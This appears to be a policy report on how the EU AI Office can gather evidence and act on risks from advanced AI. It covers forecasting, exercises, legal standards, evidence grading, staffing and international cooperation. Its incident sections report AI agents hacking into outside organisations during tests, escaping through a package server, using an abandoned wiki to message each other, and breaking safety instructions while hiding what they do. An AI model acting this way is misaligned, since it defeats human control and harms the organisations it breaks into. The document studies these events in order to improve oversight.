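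Most of these errors were underestimates of what models could do on well-defined tests. Forecasters were more likely to overestimate how fast AI would change a profession, as Hinton did, because a hospital needs more than a good test score before it stops hiring. Surveys of AI researchers also give unstable results. In 2022, respondents estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, respondents gave the same chance by 2047.

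The Office can allow for this by planning around the early end of each forecast rather than moving every forecast a few years earlier. Moving them all would be a mistake, since *AI 2027* was written with knowledge of the earlier underestimates and overestimated the pace of progress. Suppose the pooled answers give a 10% chance that a dangerous capability arrives by December 2027 and a 50% chance by June 2029, and the Office needs 12 months to build a test for it. If it works back from the median date, it will start in June 2028. If the consequences of a late test would be severe, it should work back from the 10% date and start in December 2026.

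AI models can now also make forecasts. On the Forecasting Research Institute's difficulty-adjusted Brier scale, where lower is better, GPT-4 scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5, released nearly two years later, scored 0.101. Both models are old. Running several current models on every question would cost a regulator almost nothing, though a model's forecasts might reflect its developer's optimism.

#### Forecasts with conditions

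Forecasts can also help the Office compare policies. In the survey that included the virology question, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, but only to 0.4% if governments also required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and AI developers added safeguards to their closed models.

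The experts therefore thought these measures would remove nearly all of the added risk. Nobody can check such small probabilities against events, and the same experts had badly misjudged when the capability would arrive. But their ranking of the measures may be sound even if the percentages aren't, so the Office could ask for similar estimates before it recommends a new safeguard.

### Scenarios

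At the March meeting, the Taskforce also discussed how providers could make their risk scenarios for harmful manipulation more realistic, using settings such as chatbots, other companies' applications and AI agents. These scenarios help a provider decide what to test, but a public authority needs broader ones in which ministries, hospitals and companies all have to react.

#### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, Public Health England ran a three-day exercise called Cygnus for the Department of Health. More than 950 people took part, from ministries, the health service, prisons and local emergency teams. The organisers placed them in the seventh week of an imaginary flu pandemic that could infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants decided what to do as new information came in, then wrote down where the plans had failed.

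The exercise produced a report with 22 detailed lessons, and its main finding was that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The exercise led officials to draft emergency legislation, which the government drew on for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But Britain's Covid inquiry found that the authorities had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations by June 2020. The inquiry also concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because planners had thought mostly about flu and gave too little attention to ways of stopping a different virus from spreading.

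An exercise for the AI Office could begin with a call from a hosting site on a Friday evening. Somebody has uploaded an open-weight model that can break into hospital networks, and 4,000 people have downloaded it. Participants would have to work out who has the authority to ask the site to remove it, who warns the hospitals, and whether the hospitals have anyone on duty. The Office could run this in a day with national cybersecurity agencies, two hospitals and a provider. Britain's difficulty after Cygnus was mostly that nobody finished the work, so each lesson would need a named person and a deadline.

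#### Choosing a plan without probabilities

Officials can also use scenarios to compare plans on paper. Suppose the Office can spend its money on testing closed models, on preparing for dangerous open-weight models, or half on each. It writes three scenarios and estimates the damage under each plan, in billions of euros (the figures are invented):

| Plan | Only closed models are dangerous | Open models catch up quickly | Agents from many companies interact badly | Largest regret |
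|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test closed models | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Prepare for open models | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Half of each | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's damage and the damage under the best plan for that scenario. If open models catch up quickly, testing only closed models causes damage of 9, compared with 2 under the best plan, so the regret is 7. Splitting the money has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best plan in only one scenario, where it ties with another plan.

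The method needs no probabilities, which is useful when experts disagree wildly about them. Its weakness, like that of Cygnus, is that it covers only the scenarios somebody has thought of. If nobody had thought of the scenario with open models, the largest regret from testing only closed models would have been 1, the same as from splitting the money. The Office should therefore ask somebody who disagrees with its staff to write at least one of the scenarios.

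### Horizon scanning at the food safety authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) scans for new risks to food by collecting signals from its own staff, national authorities, other agencies, scientific journals and the press. Experts from the national authorities discuss these signals in a standing network and judge whether each is new, well founded, likely to matter soon, widespread and severe.

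A presentation by EFSA (2026) shows how it sorted 11 signals in June:

| Decision | Number of signals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not further considered | 1 | A ban on genetically modified wildlife |
| Analysis ongoing | 4 | "AI-amplified trust", quantum technologies, old pollutants |
| Actions already implemented | 6 | AI-designed proteins in food, thawing permafrost, ultra-processed food |

The presentation included a request for comments on the classification, which is an easy way to catch a bad decision. The third label doesn't show what the action was, or whether EFSA would have taken it without the scan. An older case is better evidence. EFSA's scanning had picked up ciguatera, a tropical fish poisoning that had begun to appear in the Canary Islands and Madeira, and in 2016 EFSA helped fund a research project on how far it had spread in Europe.

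The list also includes AI-designed proteins, a risk that the AI Office could easily miss. These proteins fall within food scientists' field, and no indicator of model capability or chatbot use would show that a company had started to sell them. The two bodies could exchange their lists twice a year.

The AI Office has parts of a horizon-scanning process. On 16 November 2026, it presented a review of technological developments to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society. According to Uuk, the review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, subjects the Office was already following. A week later, the European Commission reports, members of the scientific panel could propose topics for their future work. This is closer to horizon scanning than the review was, because the panel's 60 experts from different fields will notice things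 that the Office's staff don't.

The Office could ask each panel member for one surprising observation every three months, with a source and a sentence on why it might matter. A small group would merge duplicates and decide what to do with the rest. It should keep the observations it rejects, with its reasons, and reread them after a year. In early 2026, for example, such a group would probably have rejected a note that AI agents had left each other messages on an abandoned website.

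Most signals will come to nothing, so the number that led the Office to do something new is a more useful measure of success than the share that prove right. In the case of the message boards, staff could have added an indicator for unexplained traffic between agents, asked the forecasters how likely a break-in was within six months, and used the case in the next exercise.

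## Turning evidence into a regulatory decision

The AI Office can add an indicator or run an exercise on a hunch, because neither affects anyone's rights. But a company can ask the EU's courts to annul an order from the Commission. Before choosing a measure, officials therefore need to know how much evidence it requires and how long it will take.

### What EU courts expect

EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A measure must be able to achieve its aim, there must be no milder measure that would work equally well, and its burden must not be excessive for what it achieves. If a model helps attackers only when they connect it to a network scanner, an order to block the scanner would probably be proportionate, but withdrawing the whole model would not, because the milder order would work. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88* describes a similar limit on national authorities, which may ask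 the Commission to use its powers over a model only where this is "necessary and proportionate".

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU also requires the Commission to give reasons for a decision that are clear enough for the company to understand and a court to check. The Commission generally can't supply missing reasons later in court. A model's score of 0.99 is not a sufficient reason unless the decision explains why that score matters. Under *Recital 164*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, including at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure, except in urgent cases.

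The precautionary principle lets an authority act against a serious risk before there is scientific proof of it. The EU treaty mentions it only for environmental policy, but the courts apply it to health as well. In 2002, they upheld an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster, although an EU scientific committee had found no immediate danger. The judges accepted incomplete evidence but ruled out bans based on a purely hypothetical risk. In 2018, the EU's General Court annulled restrictions on the pesticide fipronil because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting or not acting, as the principle requires.

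Most decisions about AI risk rest on predictions, which courts also review. The Commission once blocked the packaging company Tetra Laval from buying a maker of bottling machines because it expected the merger to harm competition later. The Commission lost in court, and in 2005 the Court of Justice confirmed that the evidence for such a forecast must be "factually accurate, reliable and consistent" and must support the conclusion.

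### Eight actions, from light to heavy

| Action | Legal test | Usual time | Evidence likely to survive a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | Accurate, and protects trade secrets | Weeks | Checked facts, with the uncertainty stated |
| Guidance | Interprets the Act without adding duties | About 3 months | Real cases in which companies read the law differently |
| Update of the Code of Practice | Covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | About 10 months | Incidents or tests that reveal a gap |
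| Designation of a model | Annex XIII criteria | Several months | Test results or user numbers that the provider can check |
| Delegated act | Stays within the power that lawmakers delegated | 6 to 12 months | Data on many models |
| Corrective measures | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | 4 to 9 months | Independent tests with access to the model |
| Withdrawal | "Necessary and appropriate", and nothing milder works | 6 to 12 months | Repeated tests, and proof that milder fixes fail |
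| Change in the law | A basis in the treaties, and proportionality | 8 months to over 3 years | An impact assessment for the whole market |

The times for guidance, the Code and legislation come from past cases, and the others are estimates.

A company usually can't have a public report annulled, because the report has no binding effect, but it can sue for damages if a false statement harms it. The Code is voluntary, so any update needs the signatories' agreement. But the Commission has some leverage through the assessment of the Code that the European Parliament and Council now require it to publish.

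Designation depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider bears it above the compute threshold, and the Commission bears it below. The same ambiguous benchmark results could therefore keep a model above the threshold on the list of models with systemic risk but be too weak to add one below it.

A delegated act, such as one revising the compute threshold, takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend this period by another three months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 during that wait alone.

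Courts normally overturn a law as disproportionate only if it is manifestly inappropriate, because they leave political choices to elected lawmakers. A law that affects every provider may therefore face a milder review than an order to withdraw one model, although passing it takes far more political support.

### Measures against a single model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission take three kinds of measure. It can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the Union. It can require the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at Union level. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

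The first kind doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk. To enforce those duties, the Commission would probably have to evaluate the model or impose a fine. The only test for the third kind is that it be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could arguably withdraw a model without evaluating it first. That would be unwise, because the Commission would then struggle to prove that no milder measure would work.

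A "serious and substantiated concern" is less than proof that harm has occurred but clearly more than the "reason to suspect" that the European Commission requires for a qualified alert.

#### Access, and emergency measures

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, makes it easier for the European Commission to get good evidence. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider can't see which tests officials run. The access must be free of constraints that materially impede the evaluation, so a provider would find it hard to justify offering only a version that refuses every dangerous request.

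The same regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks right at first sight, but danger alone is not enough. A provider might argue in court that the Commission can't give itself this power in a procedural regulation, because the section of the AI Act on the Commission's powers over models doesn't mention interim measures.

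#### Evidence the company can see

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the complete documents on file, but internal papers of the Commission and the scientific panel stay closed.

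Evidence that the Office cannot show to those lawyers, such as a memo that would expose a whistleblower, is therefore a weak basis for a fine. Officials usually have time to find better proof, because the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time a court case takes.

### The evidence dilemma

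The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Companies have already had to decide whether to act without proof of danger. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons.

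*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that waiting works especially badly with AI agents. Supervision after the event is an ineffective way to manage their risks, it argues, because nobody can fully predict what an agent will do and no company in the supply chain knows the whole system. Microsoft funds the project behind the paper. The argument is convincing for a break-in that takes an agent a few hours, but less so for harms like biased hiring, where the record of actual use is often the best evidence.

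#### Commitments fixed in advance

One answer to the dilemma is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. For example, a provider could commit to limiting access to vetted customers if its model passes half of a set of hacking tests. The best argument for such commitments is that people agree more easily on a rule before they know whom it will affect. Once a model earns a billion euros a year, arguments for waiting become more persuasive. A rule set in advance also lets companies plan for it and requires somebody to measure the indicator that triggers it.

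This approach can fail if the rule depends on the wrong number, as happened in banking. Since 1991, American law has required supervisors to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed on 10 March 2023, because the capital figure left out its unrealised losses on bonds, so the rule did not trigger intervention.

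#### Judgment case by case

The alternative is to let officials judge each case individually. They can then respond to events that no rule-writer foresaw, such as agents using an abandoned wiki as a message board, and take context into account, as proportionality requires.

The same bank's supervisors had seen many of its problems, and it had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof.

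The AI Office could decide in advance what triggers a procedure without deciding the outcome. If an open-weight model passed the hacking tests, the Office would have 14 days to open an evaluation or publish its reasons for not doing so. It probably couldn't make withdrawal automatic, because it has to give reasons for each decision and consider milder measures. The AI Act's compute threshold already works a bit like this, since providers whose models reach it can object.

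### A simple grading of evidence

Officials could grade the evidence for a risk from 1 to 5:

| Grade | Evidence | Normally enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One unverified report | An informal question to the provider |
| 2 | Two independent sources, or one whose records the Office has checked | A formal request for information |
| 3 | A test by the provider, or by outsiders using the public product | Guidance, designation, or a demand for access |
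| 4 | An independent test with full access to the model | Corrective measures |
| 5 | A second team's successful repeat of that test, also with access | Withdrawal |

The regulator lowers the grade of evidence by one if its source benefits from the result. It therefore downgrades a provider's reassuring test, but not one in which the provider found its own model dangerous. The regulator gives no grade to a model's explanation of its behaviour by itself, because such explanations can be plausible without being true, as Reed and colleagues point out.

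The grade measures how sure the Office is, not how bad the harm would be. If the harm would be severe and irreversible, the Office could reasonably take a temporary measure at one grade lower than usual. For delegated acts and new laws, evidence from many models matters more than a high grade. For example, grade 3 results for thirty models are a better reason to change a general rule than a grade 5 result for one.

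### One risk from first report to decision

In a hypothetical case, an anonymous post on 1 March claims that Model K, which is on the systemic-risk list, can guide a beginner into a waterworks' control system. This is grade 1 evidence, so the Office publishes nothing and asks the provider whether it has tested for this capability.

By 12 March, a national cybersecurity agency has logged attempted attacks on two waterworks, and one attacker's saved conversations with K match the logs. The evidence is now grade 2. The Office formally requests the provider's hacking tests, stating the legal basis, purpose and deadline, as the European Commission's *Article 91* requires.

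The provider answers on 9 April that K refuses 97% of such requests. Its test would be grade 3 but loses a grade because the provider benefits from the result. Even if accurate, the figure isn't very reassuring, because an attacker who asked 50 times would have a 78% chance of at least one answer if each attempt were independent.

The Commission demands access and appoints experts, who ask 40 students with no security training to attack a replica of a waterworks. Of the 20 who use K, 14 get in, compared with 3 of the 20 who use an older model and a search engine. The difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 30 to 80. This is grade 4. The comparison with an older model matters because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes the word "specific".

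A second team gets a similar result on a different replica, where 11 of 20 people get in with K and 4 of 20 get in without it. This brings the evidence to grade 5. When the team tests K without its network scanner, only 4 of 20 get in. The test is too small to rule out a small remaining effect, but blocking the scanner seems to remove most of the danger, so withdrawing K would be disproportionate.

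In talks with the Office, the provider offers to restrict the scanner to vetted customers, for K and for later versions until they pass the same test. On 20 July, almost five months after the post, the Commission makes this commitment binding. Without the clause on later versions, the decision might already apply only to an outdated model.

If attacks had begun to succeed in April, the Commission could not have waited that long. It could have looked for an infringement, such as the provider skipping a hacking test that its own framework required, and suspended the scanner as an interim measure.

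### Reviews under Article 112

Some evidence points to a gap in the law rather than a problem with one model. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets dates for looking for such gaps:

- Every year, the Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the list of banned practices in Article 5.
- By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it reports on whether Annex III needs new areas, whether more systems need transparency rules and whether supervision works. It must also evaluate the AI Office by the same date.
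- By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it reviews the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency.
- By 2 August 2031, it assesses enforcement.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the European Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline for the first yearly review. The Council received the Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026) on 20 May 2026.

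By then, lawmakers had dealt with one gap. In a letter that Bertuzzi reported in March, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. The Digital Omnibus negotiators reached agreement on 7 May, 13 days before the review arrived, and the new ban has applied since 2 December. The ban took effect less than nine months after the letter was reported only because a suitable bill was already under negotiation.

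The Office could hardly have solved this problem through designation, since older models can also make such images. The Commission also can't extend the list of banned practices by delegated act. Unless a system is intended for making such images, the ban covers it only if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Officials will therefore need good tests to enforce the ban, since one screenshot doesn't show that the result is reproducible.

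Article 112 also requires the Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels, but sets no deadline. The methodology is meant for deciding which systems to add to the high-risk, banned and transparency lists. Assessing systemic risk from general-purpose models isn't among its stated uses, although the Office could apply much of the methodology to that too.

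The method has to build on criteria already in the Act. Article 7 lists those for high-risk systems, including how widely a system is used, what harm it has already caused, how much people depend on its results and how easily those results can be reversed. The Office could grade the evidence for each criterion. A "participative" method takes submissions from outsiders, and well-funded groups will probably submit the most, so officials should weigh submissions by evidence grade rather than count them. They could test a draft on sexual deepfakes, using only what was known in August 2025. If the draft didn't flag them as a candidate for a ban, it would need more work.

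### The ethics group's advice

On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. Their advice, which doesn't bind the Commission, is to let lower-risk uses of AI move faster and to apply stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards to uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. This is consistent with acting on weaker evidence when a mistake would be permanent.

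They also call for continuous monitoring, incident reporting and learning from near misses, and want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of its developers. Without that ability, the Office would rarely get beyond grade 3.

Claims of human oversight also need evidence. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) describes a hypothetical housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check an AI system's ranking of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each name. She can change any placement but can't see what the system left out. A company could still truthfully report that a person reviews every decision, so an official should ask how long each review takes and how often the clerk changes the ranking. The official could also insert a few obviously wrong placements to see whether she catches them.

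## Staffing the work, sharing it with other authorities and testing it

An official who asks how long a company's staff spend on each review can expect to be asked the same about the AI Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July 2026 that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. Henna Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The New York Times also counted about 40 in September (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The gap may reflect departures or a different way of counting.

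Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together and reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts there during 2027. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions 38 additional people, but these are probably mostly the same posts, so adding the 38 to the 40 would count most of them twice.

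Critics want more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already called for 200 in the two units in December 2024.

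METR's review of Anthropic, which examined mainly one question, took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or 28 person-weeks. If each of 36 staff works 44 weeks a year, the unit has about 1,600 person-weeks, so reviewing ten companies that thoroughly once a year would take about 17% of its time. Broader reviews would take longer, and the same 36 people also have to read model reports, test models, follow up incidents and prepare cases that can withstand a court challenge.

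### Why hiring is slow

The post of head of the safety unit was vacant from June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The post of lead scientific adviser took even longer to fill. The Commission advertised it in late 2024, and it was still empty the following May (Euronews, 2025). Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on proving that automated systems behave as intended, got the job in summer 2026. He will support the assessment of models and the Office's testing work (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

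Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's recruitment problems to pay, citizenship rules and slow procedures. In 2025, the Office advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. It can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime.

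The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has fewer of these problems. It can pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. In August 2025, it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. At least two people had left the AI Office for AISI that year. AISI began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, though the sums may cover different periods.

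The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which enforces a law and so needs lawyers and people to handle complaints. AISI has no law to enforce, so its staff can spend their time on research and tests. But it can't compel a company to cooperate. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. If AISI became a regulator, it might lose some of the goodwill that gets it early access to models.

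### Buying expertise

The AI Office buys some of the expertise it can't hire. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million, divided into six lots. Four cover the risks specified in the Code of Practice, and a fifth covers sociotechnical risks. The sixth covers the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission.

The non-profit FAR.AI leads the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, working with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. They will spend three years building threat models and tests, trying to get AI models to give dangerous help, and regularly briefing the Commission on new models and incidents, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consultancy Technopolis is responsible for the sociotechnical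 work, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*.

If all the lots last three years and split the money equally, each gets about €500,000 a year. That would pay for perhaps four or five specialists, so the contracts can supplement the unit but not replace it. AISI also hires contractors, despite its larger staff. In July 2025 it signed a contract for testing cyber and autonomous capabilities, having received 18 bids, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

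The field is so small that roles overlap. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sits on the scientific panel, which may have to judge a warning based on FAR.AI's tests. The European Commission's list of panel members, updated on 5 November, still includes Abate, who now advises the Office that the panel is supposed to warn. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, which helps, but members should also abstain from votes on their own work.

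### The criticism and the reply

After the summer's hacking incidents, Voss said the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-changing field and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition politics. Uuk also cites the New York Times' finding that limited staff and money have hampered enforcement.

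Virkkunen has replied that the EU will keep enforcing its rules. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Virkkunen repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. In the reply to Parliament, Virkkunen pointed to the staff's technical backgrounds and to support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

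This shows more about whether the staff are qualified than about whether there are enough of them. The 40 planned posts suggest the Commission partly agrees with its critics. It could settle more of the argument by publishing how long it takes to act on an incident.

### What the Office can share

Other authorities can save the Office work, but only if it can tell them what it knows. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees confidentiality. AISI is not a regulator, so it's unclear whether such an arrangement could include it. The table combines these limits with some suggestions where the law leaves room:

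| Material | EU authorities | Institutes abroad | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of test methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden test questions | Only those who run the test | Under a secrecy agreement | No |
| Patterns in incidents, without names | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Full incident reports | Those who need them for their duties | With the company's consent, or under an arrangement | No |
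| Model weights and training methods | Rarely | Almost never | No |

Every additional copy of the hidden test questions makes a leak more likely. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice describes the new evaluation tools as "private to the Commission". Two authorities can still help each other if each writes its own test of the same ability and they compare only the results. If both tests show that a model can break into an industrial control system, the evidence is stronger than if both authorities had used the same questions.

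Removing names from an incident report may not conceal the company's identity when only about a dozen companies train such models. A warning to other laboratories can often leave out other details too. For example, "An agent reached the internet through a package server during a cyber test" is enough for them to know what to check, and it doesn't reveal which model it was or how the company trained it.

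### National authorities and the AI Board

National authorities see most AI products, while the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the systems EU institutions use. The AI Board is the obvious place to combine what they know. On 18 November, it reviewed AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and heard from the chair of the scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

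But the Board next meets in early March, more than three months later. That is soon enough for comparing trends but much too late for responding to an escaped agent, so authorities also need a shared contact list and somebody on duty. Under its new rules, the Board will elect a chair for two years, which should at least make it easier to know whom to call.

The Office could also share more information within the Commission, which has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Uuk summarises a proposal by Lena-Maria Böswald, of the think tank interface, that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. They would have to fill the matrix mainly with public data or get the companies' consent, because there are limits on sharing information collected under one law with the team enforcing the other.

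### The network of institutes and the proposed international body

In November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US held the first meeting of an international network, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Such a network is well suited to comparing test methods. If ten institutes run the same test on the same public model and get different scores, they learn how much scores depend on the tester.

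Finland and Norway want something more permanent. Their original statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Uuk describes the initiative as a call for an international body to monitor AI safety, but the statement is more cautious. It doesn't mention monitoring, though someone would have to measure capabilities to know when a threshold had been crossed.

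The statement also calls for mandatory testing before release, enough access for independent evaluators and shared reporting of serious incidents. When it appeared on 21 September, it had 22 signatures, from leaders of 20 countries and von der Leyen. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that four days later 26 countries supported it, but not the US or China.

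Without those two countries, the body would have no authority over most leading developers in their home countries. Its members could still agree on what to demand from any company that sells in their markets, and countries without their own institute could rely on its tests. Verification would be the hard part, because an inspector can't confirm what happens in a data centre in Texas or Guizhou without permission to inspect it.

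Smaller agreements are moving faster. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to work together more closely on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

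### A shared assessment from the UN panel

Governments can also share an assessment without sharing the confidential data. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established a panel of 40 independent experts whose findings don't need UN approval. The panel published its first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face, on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed its role.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the brief. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that this could happen when a system has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the incident.

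The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, a lapse that a company can fix fairly quickly. More worryingly, the panel thinks current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, which better network security wouldn't prevent. The brief separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

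The panel gives a small country with no evaluators of its own the same careful account as everyone else. But it can't compel a company to hand over its logs, and its reports don't prescribe policy. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also sits on the EU's scientific panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. So if all three groups give the same warning, officials should count that as fewer than three independent opinions.

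### Five measures of whether monitoring works

More staff and more partners are worth the money only if the Office notices problems earlier or makes better decisions. Five measures would show whether it does:

- **Event to knowledge:** the days between an event and the Office learning of it.
- **Knowledge to action:** the days from then until the Office first does something about it.
- **Share caught:** of all the events that eventually become known, the share the Office knew about before the public did.
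- **False alarms:** the number of false alarms for each real one.
- **Decisions changed:** how often monitoring led the Office to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done.

The first measure can make recent quarters look better than they were. Suppose ten events happen every quarter, and five come to light after 10 days and five after 200. On 31 December, the average delay for events from the first quarter is 105 days. For the fourth quarter it is 10 days, because the slower five haven't come to light yet. The Office would seem about ten times faster although nothing had changed. It should compare quarters only at the same age, for example by measuring each one a year after it ended.

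The last measure is easy to inflate, since officials can nearly always say that a report influenced them. Before reading a report, they should write down what they plan to do.

#### The measures applied to Anthropic's three intrusions

On Friday 31 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Event to knowledge | Unclear. The Associated Press report gives no date for the intrusions. A Commission official said that Anthropic had told the Commission before the public. |
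| Knowledge to action | 24 days from the disclosure to the first formal requests for information on 24 August, and two to three months to the formal questions about the intrusions in October |
| Share caught | Caught, because the company reported it |
| False alarms | Only the Office's own records could show this |
| Decisions changed | The panel's special meeting on 9 October, and the October questions |

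The 24-day figure makes the Office look somewhat faster than it was. Mätzler gives the date of the August requests, and Anthropic was reportedly among the recipients, but nothing links those requests to the intrusions. However, the Office had no power to send a formal request until 2 August, and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily before October. The fair criticism is therefore that the Office took at least two months to ask formally about an incident it already knew about.

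One event is too few to estimate the share of events the Office catches. At least three other similar cases occurred in 2026: Hugging Face, the German wiki and RubyGems. The Office apparently heard about Hugging Face before the public did, received a report on the wiki at an unknown date, and got no formal report on RubyGems. It therefore caught two or three of the four. Even with four events, if two were caught, the 95% range for the share runs from 7% to 93%. It's more telling that all four came to light through companies and outside researchers, and that none is known to have been detected by the Office's own indicators.

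### Back-testing

The Office can get more data by testing its current rules on past events, much as banking supervisors test their indicators on past crises. For each event, and for a sample of quiet weeks, staff apply the rules using only information that was available 30 days earlier.

Suppose the rules flag 5 of 12 past events and 6 of 48 quiet weeks. They catch 42% of the events and raise 1.2 false alarms for each event caught. This sample has four quiet weeks per event. If there are really 40, the same rules would raise about 60 false alarms over 480 quiet weeks, or 12 for each event caught.

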